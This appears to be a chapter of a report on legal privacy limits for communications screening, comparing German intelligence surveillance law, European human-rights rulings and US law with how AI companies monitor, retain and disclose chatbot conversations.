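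## What privacy limits apply, and who enforces them?

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court accepts that the BND, the country's foreign intelligence service, may search international traffic for signs of cyberattacks without suspecting anyone in advance. But in 2024 it found the power unconstitutional because the law lacked safeguards, including one the BND was already applying voluntarily. AI companies generally need no outside approval before they screen a conversation. The main legal limits on them concern what they tell users, how long they keep the text and whom they give it to.

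### What the German court allowed

The judges considered the search a particularly serious intrusion because it can affect anyone. They weighed this against the danger of cyberattacks on hospitals, transport, and water and energy supplies, which they thought could do as much harm as an armed attack.

The court also considered who does the searching. The BND gathers intelligence about other countries and, in principle, has no power to act on it. The court wrote that such a broad power to search would be disproportionate if a domestic security agency held it.

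The law fell short in four areas, and the court set temporary conditions for three of them.

| Area | What was wrong | Condition until new rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic traffic | The BND filtered it out, but no law required this | The BND must filter it automatically and delete whatever slips through |
| Core of private life | The wording allowed search terms about the intimate lives of foreigners abroad | The BND may not use such terms against anyone |
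| Records of the surveillance | The BND had to destroy them at the end of the following year | The BND must keep records that may matter for notifying people or for a court case |
| Oversight | The members of the approving committee served part-time, and none had to have worked as a judge | None |

In the third row, the fault is that the BND destroyed its records too early. If it captured someone's messages in March 2022, renewed the surveillance several times and told the person in 2025, it would have destroyed the record of what it did in 2022 at the end of 2023. The person could sue but might be unable to prove anything. To protect privacy, an agency may therefore need to keep more data about its own conduct, even as it keeps less data about other people.

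The court was strict about oversight because the committee has to take the place of a judge when people never learn of the surveillance. It also objected that the interior ministry could change the BND's application without giving reasons, so the committee could not properly check the change.

### The replacement law

The Bundestag passed a new intelligence law on 13 November 2026 by 308 votes to 190, with 71 abstentions, according to its *Gesetzentwurf zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts* (2026). The law's supporters wanted it to do much more than meet the court's deadline. *Nachrichtendienstreform beschlossen* (2026), from beck-aktuell, reports that German authorities prevented a number of planned terrorist attacks only because foreign agencies, such as American ones, supplied the decisive tip. The government wants to depend less on foreign agencies.

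The most important change for screening concerns traffic that matches no search term, which the BND deleted immediately under the procedure the court examined. The reform would let the BND store the content of communications for up to six months and metadata for up to 12 months, according to the Federal Government's *Intelligence services legislation to be reformed*, a summary of the bill the cabinet approved.

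In *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts*, written for the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders, Mihr, Jung and Härting (2026) point to the explanatory notes of a July draft. The notes say that the BND may search the stored material with terms it acquires later. If the purchasing clerk writes to the chemicals dealer in March and the BND first hears of the dealer in June, an analyst could still find the clerk's e-mail, which would be gone under the old procedure. *Germany’s Emerging Intelligence Governance Paradigm* (2026) calls the purpose of the retention "cold-start" analysis.

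This would let the BND find messages that its first search missed. But messages that gave no reason for suspicion when they crossed the cable would remain open for half a year to searches using criteria devised after they were written.

The July draft also changed the cap on the volume of interception, from 20% of the capacity of the chosen routes to 15% of the capacity of all telecommunications networks. Mihr and colleagues show how little the new cap restricts, using the internet exchange in Frankfurt, which has a capacity of 200 terabits a second but whose traffic peaked at 19.64 terabits a second over the previous five years. Fifteen per cent of that capacity is 30 terabits a second, so the BND could copy everything that passes through. The old cap would have allowed 40 terabits a second, so it would not have limited interception at this exchange either. A cap of 15% of peak traffic would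 allow about 2.9 terabits a second.

The July draft would also loosen the limits on searching for identifiers. The old law barred the BND from searching for the telephone number of the hacker's accomplice in Dresden. The draft allowed such searches in exceptional cases, for example to avert a considerable danger to an especially important interest. Mihr and colleagues object that the BND itself would largely decide which cases qualify.

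In *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf des Gesetzes zur Reform der Nachrichtendienste*, a legal opinion for the civil liberties group GFF, Schantz (2026) argues that the constitutional court gave the BND so much freedom to search because the BND had no power to act against threats. The reform would give it that power, for instance by letting it shut down a foreign server before a cyberattack. The court wrote in 2024 that only an authority without operational powers for public security may carry out this kind of surveillance, which supports Schantz's argument.

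Nina Warken, the minister responsible for the BND, told parliament that the agency could not stand by when nobody else was able to stop a particularly serious threat (Hausding, 2026, *Bundestag reformiert das Nachrichtendienstrecht*). The court might accept a narrow power to disable servers more readily than a power to arrest people. But the government has weakened one of the court's reasons for approving the search, and will probably have to defend this before the same judges.

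Schantz also found no rule in the draft requiring a person to check the results of an AI analysis. The draft provided for spot checks, and allowed automated systems to respond to some cyberattacks on their own by deleting data or redirecting traffic. The BND may well have people check the results anyway. But the old law didn't require it to filter domestic traffic either, and the court ruled that good practice was no substitute for a legal duty.

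These criticisms concern the July draft, which the governing parties amended before the vote. Leisegang and Biselli write in *An welchen Stellen Union und SPD die Geheimdienstreform ausbauen* (2026) that the amendments improved protection for people with a professional duty of confidentiality but strengthened oversight only slightly. They still expect the law to end up before the constitutional court.

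### What the European Court of Human Rights requires

In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights accepted bulk interception in principle but required safeguards throughout the process. An independent body must authorise the interception, the agency must consider at each stage whether its next step is necessary and proportionate, and independent bodies must supervise the work and review it afterwards.

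National law has to settle eight matters:

- the grounds for bulk interception
- the circumstances in which an agency may intercept a person's communications
- the procedure for authorisation
- the procedure for selecting, examining and using material
- the precautions for sharing it
- the limits on how long interception lasts and how long the agency keeps the material
- supervision by an independent authority
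- independent review after the event

Britain's system failed in three respects. A government minister, rather than an independent body, approved the warrants. The warrant applications did not state which categories of selectors the agency would use. And analysts could add selectors linked to identifiable people, such as the clerk's e-mail address, without prior approval from anyone else in the agency.

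The court recognised that a warrant might not be able to list every selector, so it required less than German law has required of the BND. It was stricter about journalists, requiring a judge or similarly independent body to approve selectors that an agency knows are connected to a journalist, or that will probably pick out confidential journalistic material.

Britain had already replaced the law by the time of the judgment, and judicial commissioners now have to approve a minister's decision to issue a bulk warrant. The case therefore changed British practice less than one would expect from the finding of a violation, but it gives the other countries in the Council of Europe a list they can check their own laws against.

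### What a company may read

These judgments bind governments. An AI company's permission to read conversations starts with its contract, in which users typically accept monitoring for misuse. A contract is a weak safeguard when the company writes it alone and few people read it. But it does at least give users notice that a reviewer may see their conversations, whereas the clerk had no agreement with the agency that copied the e-mail.

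In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for each use of personal data, so a contract alone is not enough. To monitor for misuse, a company will probably rely on its "legitimate interests", which means showing that the monitoring is necessary and that users' rights do not outweigh the company's reasons. It must also collect no more data than it needs, delete data it no longer needs, and give people a copy of their data on request, with some exceptions.

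The GDPR gives extra protection to information about health, politics, religion and sexual life. People discuss all of these with chatbots, and a classifier checking whether a message about poison is dangerous also has to process what the message says about the user's depression. A company therefore needs a further justification for some of what it screens, and the GDPR has no obvious one for misuse monitoring in general.

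It also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. An automatic refusal to answer one question would hardly count, but a ban might if it cuts a freelance programmer off from the tool she works with. This gives companies a legal as well as a practical reason to have a person check serious cases.

US federal law has no general equivalent of the GDPR. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 mainly controls disclosure. It lets a provider look at what it stores but forbids many providers from giving the content to others. They may still do so with the user's consent, to protect their own rights or property, or to the government if they believe in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay.

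The emergency exception fits an imminent threat much better than a vague one. OpenAI now refers some users who have named no target or date, and such a case may be serious but not an emergency. The company might then rely on the consent in its terms of service.

It might also argue that the Act doesn't protect these conversations at all. Congress wrote the Act for e-mail and rented computing. It bans providers of computing services from disclosing content only if they have no right to use that content for anything except storage and processing. A chatbot company that may train its models on conversations arguably has such a right. If courts agreed, users who allow training would have less protection under the Act than business customers whose contracts forbid it.

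### When a company searches for the government

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government, but it doesn't apply to a private company that searches for its own reasons. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), employees of a delivery company opened a damaged parcel, found bags of white powder and called federal drug agents. The Supreme Court held that the agents didn't need a warrant to look at what the employees had already seen, because it was no longer private.

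The agents could not have searched further on the same basis, and that limit matters for automated screening. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's filter flagged one of an e-mail's four attachments because it matched a known image of child abuse. An analyst at the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the clearing house for reports of such images, opened the e-mail and looked at all four attachments. A federal appeals court treated NCMEC as part of the government and ruled that it had gone beyond AOL's search.

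Appeals courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to open a file that a company's software has flagged but no employee has viewed. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), one court ruled that police needed a warrant to look at unopened images that Google had matched by hash. Others have allowed police to look without one, because a hash match makes it almost certain what the file contains.

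A classifier's flag is much less certain than a hash match, and the police would still have to read the conversation to learn what the user wrote. If a company sent them flagged conversations that no reviewer had read, a court that follows *Wilson* would probably require the police to get a warrant before reading them, if it thought the user still had a right to privacy in the conversations. If a reviewer had read them first, the police could more easily argue that they had only repeated the company's search. Human review may therefore affect whether prosecutors can use the evidence, whether or not it improves the decision.

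The Fourth Amendment also applies to a company's searches if the company acts as an agent of the government. Courts commonly ask whether the government knew of the search and went along with it, and whether the company was trying to help the police or had reasons of its own. OpenAI and Anthropic have their own reasons, such as protecting their reputations and avoiding lawsuits. A meeting with the police about how to send reports would not make them government agents, but a police request to search certain users' old conversations for a particular phrase might.

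A legal duty to scan would make it much harder to argue that a provider acts independently of the government. Strong official encouragement can also be enough to bring a private search under the Fourth Amendment. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the amendment even to drug and alcohol tests that federal rules permitted private railways to conduct but did not require, because the government had removed legal obstacles to the tests and made clear that it wanted them and a share of the results.

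Congress seems to have avoided this problem for child abuse images. Providers must report apparent violations they know about, but the same statute says they don't have to look for any. A law that required AI companies to scan for planned violence could give defendants a way to exclude the evidence it produced. The courts might still allow the scanning, as they allowed the railway tests, if they decided it served a special need beyond ordinary policing. That would be hard to argue if the law's purpose was to send suspects to the police.

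The EU's Digital Services Act draws a similar line. It forbids governments to impose a general duty on online services to monitor what they carry or store, but a hosting service that becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety must promptly tell the authorities. It isn't settled how far a private chat with an AI model counts as hosting. If it does, a company that screens more will have to report more cases, so the reporting duty may discourage the screening that leads to reports.

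### How long the text stays

A chatbot company keeps most conversations for reasons unrelated to misuse. Users want to return to old chats, and the company may want to train its models on them. In late 2025, the published policies for personal accounts set these periods:

| Service | Ordinary conversations | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Longer for security or legal reasons |
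| Claude (Anthropic) | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; up to five years if the user allows training | Up to two years for conversations flagged as violations, and seven years for the classifier's scores |
| Gemini (Google) | 18 months unless the user chooses another period | Up to three years for conversations that human reviewers have seen |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | 18 months unless the user deletes them sooner | |

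Google's reviewers read conversations to improve the product as well as to enforce rules, so its three-year retention period also applies to users who are not suspected of misuse.

A false alarm can extend how long a company keeps someone's text. If a classifier at Anthropic wrongly flags a chapter of a thriller and nobody corrects the error, Anthropic may keep the conversation for two years and the classifier's score for seven, even if the novelist deletes the conversation. Under the BND's old procedure, by contrast, an analyst who found that a match was irrelevant had to delete it.

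Keeping flagged conversations preserves evidence for users who appeal against bans, and it lets reviewers make better decisions by seeing a pattern over several months instead of a single message. Neither reason applies once the company has dismissed the flag. If the company then deleted the text but kept a short record that a reviewer had opened it, it would protect the novelist and still let an auditor check the reviewer's work. This would be close to what the German court required of the BND.

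Business customers have lawyers who can often negotiate shorter retention periods, or no retention at all. People with free accounts have to accept the standard terms, so the users most likely to tell a chatbot about their illnesses and quarrels tend to have the least control over how long the provider keeps those conversations.

### Official demands for logs

Once a company has a log, other people can ask for it. Under the Stored Communications Act, US investigators can use a subpoena, a demand that usually needs no judge's approval, to get basic details such as a user's name and payment method. They need a court order for many other records, and in practice a warrant for message content. OpenAI's policy is to require a warrant or its equivalent before handing over conversations.

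To get a warrant, investigators must persuade a judge that they will probably find evidence of a crime. This is a stronger safeguard than the company's referral rule, which involves no judge. But a warrant can reach conversations that no classifier flagged, so a company that keeps every conversation exposes far more about its users to the police than its screening would.

Logs can also become evidence in disputes that don't involve the users whose conversations they record. After the *New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, a US court ordered the company in May 2025 to preserve conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had asked it to delete. The order covered new conversations until that September. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million conversations with users' names removed. Removing names only partly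 protects users' privacy, because people often mention their employer, town or relatives in the text.

Intelligence agencies have separate powers to demand data. Germany's reform lets the domestic intelligence service request information from payment companies, online platforms and carmakers, according to beck-aktuell. Whether an AI provider counts as an online platform will depend on the law's definitions. If it does, the two forms of screening could overlap, because an agency could ask the provider about an account that the agency's own search had found.

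Not keeping the text is the surest protection against all such demands. A company that deleted unflagged conversations after a week could give a court only a week of them. But it could no longer check what its filters had missed, and users would lose their chat histories.

### Learning about use without reading conversations

A company that only wants to know how people use its model doesn't need a reviewer to read their chats. Anthropic built Clio for this purpose, and Tamkin, McCain and colleagues describe it in *Clio* (2024). A language model is first instructed to summarise each conversation without identifying details. The system groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio discards groups with too few users or conversations, and another model checks the descriptions for private information before an analyst sees them.

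An analyst using Clio might learn that several thousand people asked for help with tax returns, without seeing anyone's income. In a test on artificial conversations with known topics, Clio reconstructed the distribution of topics with 94% accuracy.

It can also reveal misuse that a classifier for single conversations misses. Anthropic used it to find a network of accounts that wrote spam to manipulate search engines, whose requests looked unremarkable individually but formed a conspicuous group. Once the company acts against the accounts in a group, however, it is investigating people rather than compiling statistics, and the privacy protection in the summaries no longer shields them.

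Clio's protection depends on language models following instructions, so a summary could still include a rare illness or an unusual job. Researchers at Google tried to replace this with a mathematical guarantee in *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). Their system uses differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single record can change the published result by much. If M is the system, D is a set of conversations and D′ is the same set with one conversation added or removed, then for every set of possible results S

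Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The company chooses ε (epsilon), which limits one conversation's influence on the report, and δ (delta), a tiny allowance for cases in which that limit fails. Suppose ε is 1 and δ is small enough to ignore. If a report would have a 1% chance of mentioning a rare disease without a user's conversation, including the conversation can raise that chance to at most about 2.7%. Someone who reads about the disease in the report therefore learns very little about whether this user has it.

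The strength of the guarantee depends on what counts as one record. If it protects single conversations and someone has 20 conversations about the disease, the limits multiply, and the factor grows from e to e²⁰, or about 485 million, which is too large to protect that person. A company should therefore apply the guarantee to everything a user writes, which requires more noise and makes the results less detailed. *Urania* builds its descriptions from keywords that pass through the noisy process, so it loses some of the detail that a system like Clio keeps.

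No improvement to this method can make it find a lone attacker, because it is designed to give nearly the same result whether or not any one person is in the data. A company can use it to learn that requests about a certain poison have doubled, and perhaps to decide which classifier to build next, but the company has to go back to the logs to find out who is making the requests.

### Who can stop a search

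The bodies that oversee the two kinds of screening differ mainly in when they act and whether they can stop anything.

| Body | When it acts | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Germany's Article 10 Committee | Before each surveillance order | Refuse consent, which stops the search |
| US surveillance court | About once a year | Refuse or demand changes to the programme's rules and categories, but not choose targets |
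| PCLOB | Usually afterwards | Publish findings and recommendations |
| European data protection authorities | Usually afterwards | Fine a company or order it to stop |
| A company's appeals team | After a ban | Restore the account |

Germany's Independent Oversight Council, an existing body, is to take over the committee's work. The government says this will end fragmented oversight and create a rigorous, court-like procedure. Mihr and colleagues doubt the council will be strong enough. Under the July draft, its court-like part would have eight members instead of six, but it would now cover all the federal intelligence services. Nobody would represent the people under surveillance. If an agency ignored an instruction from the council, the only consequence would be a report to the parliamentary oversight committee. The council's first public report would cover 2028 to 2030.

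The draft also removed the data protection commissioner's role in supervising the BND. Schantz regrets this because the commissioner's office has technical experts, and lawyers will find it hard to judge a self-learning search system without them.

An agency may break the rules even when its overseers have strong legal powers. In an opinion from April 2022, the US surveillance court described more than 278,000 improper FBI searches, over several years, of messages collected under Section 702. FBI staff had searched for people arrested during the protests after the police killing of George Floyd, and for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Only eight of the identifiers in the donor search were linked closely enough to foreign influence to meet the standard. The court still approved the programme for another year.

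The abuse came to light because the FBI's system recorded each search and Department of Justice lawyers checked samples. The FBI then required staff to opt in to searching Section 702 data, which the system had previously included by default, and to give written reasons for searches about Americans. According to ODNI, FBI searches using Americans' identifiers fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 57,094 in 2023. Small changes to the search tool seem to have greatly reduced these searches, although the figures cannot show how many useful searches the FBI also gave up.

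Outside checks on American agencies have since become weaker, because PCLOB has too few members to vote.

AI companies mostly oversee themselves. Nobody outside the company has to approve a new classifier, a lower threshold or a new category of forbidden use. Users can appeal only the company's actions against them. Transparency reports would be more useful for privacy if they also included how many conversations human reviewers opened and how many of those broke no rule.

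Outside auditors may change this. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire one by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may have to choose auditors before anyone knows exactly what to audit. The commitments are voluntary and concern safety. An auditor who looked only for dangerous conversations that screening had missed would push a company to screen more. To protect privacy as well, the auditor would need to see records of which conversations reviewers opened, much as the Department of Justice saw the FBI's searches.

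### Do people hold back?

The German constitution protects private communication partly to keep people from staying silent or changing what they say because they expect the state to be listening. Germany's constitutional court explains this in a press release, *The Federal Intelligence Service’s powers to conduct strategic surveillance of international telecommunications* (2024). Edward Snowden's disclosures in June 2013 let researchers test whether this happens, because people suddenly learned about surveillance that had been going on for years.

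Marthews and Tucker, in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2017), compared Google searches in the United States and 40 of its trading partners before and after the disclosures. They had people rate how likely search terms were to get someone into trouble, and found that searches fell for terms people thought might get them into trouble with the US government. Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) found that visits to Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism dropped immediately after the disclosures and then continued to decline.

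Both studies measured what people did, which is better evidence than asking them. Neither can fully rule out other causes, such as changes in the news, though a gradual loss of interest in terrorism is unlikely to explain the sudden drop in June 2013. The studies also can't establish who stopped reading. Fewer visits might be welcome if the missing readers were planning attacks, but there are vastly more curious students, and losing their visits would be a loss.

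PEN America, a writers' organisation, surveyed 528 American writers in autumn 2013. About one in six said they had avoided writing or speaking about a particular topic because of surveillance, and 24% said they had avoided certain topics in phone calls or emails. Writers with strong feelings about surveillance were probably more likely to reply, so these shares may be too high for writers in general.

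There is much less evidence about chatbot users, and the results from 2013 may not apply to them. People who searched Google had no reason to think that an employee would read their query. Chatbot companies disclose that reviewers may read flagged conversations, though a chatbot's sympathetic tone may make users forget this.

OpenAI could look for signs of self-censorship without anyone reading a conversation. It could use differentially private counts to compare how often users mentioned violent thoughts in the weeks before and after the news about Tumbler Ridge, both in Canada, where coverage was probably heaviest, and in countries where few people heard the news. The shooting itself would also have made people talk about violence, so the company would have to separate users' remarks about the news from remarks about themselves. If users' remarks about their own violent thoughts fell only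 in Canada, that would suggest that some people had become afraid to mention them.
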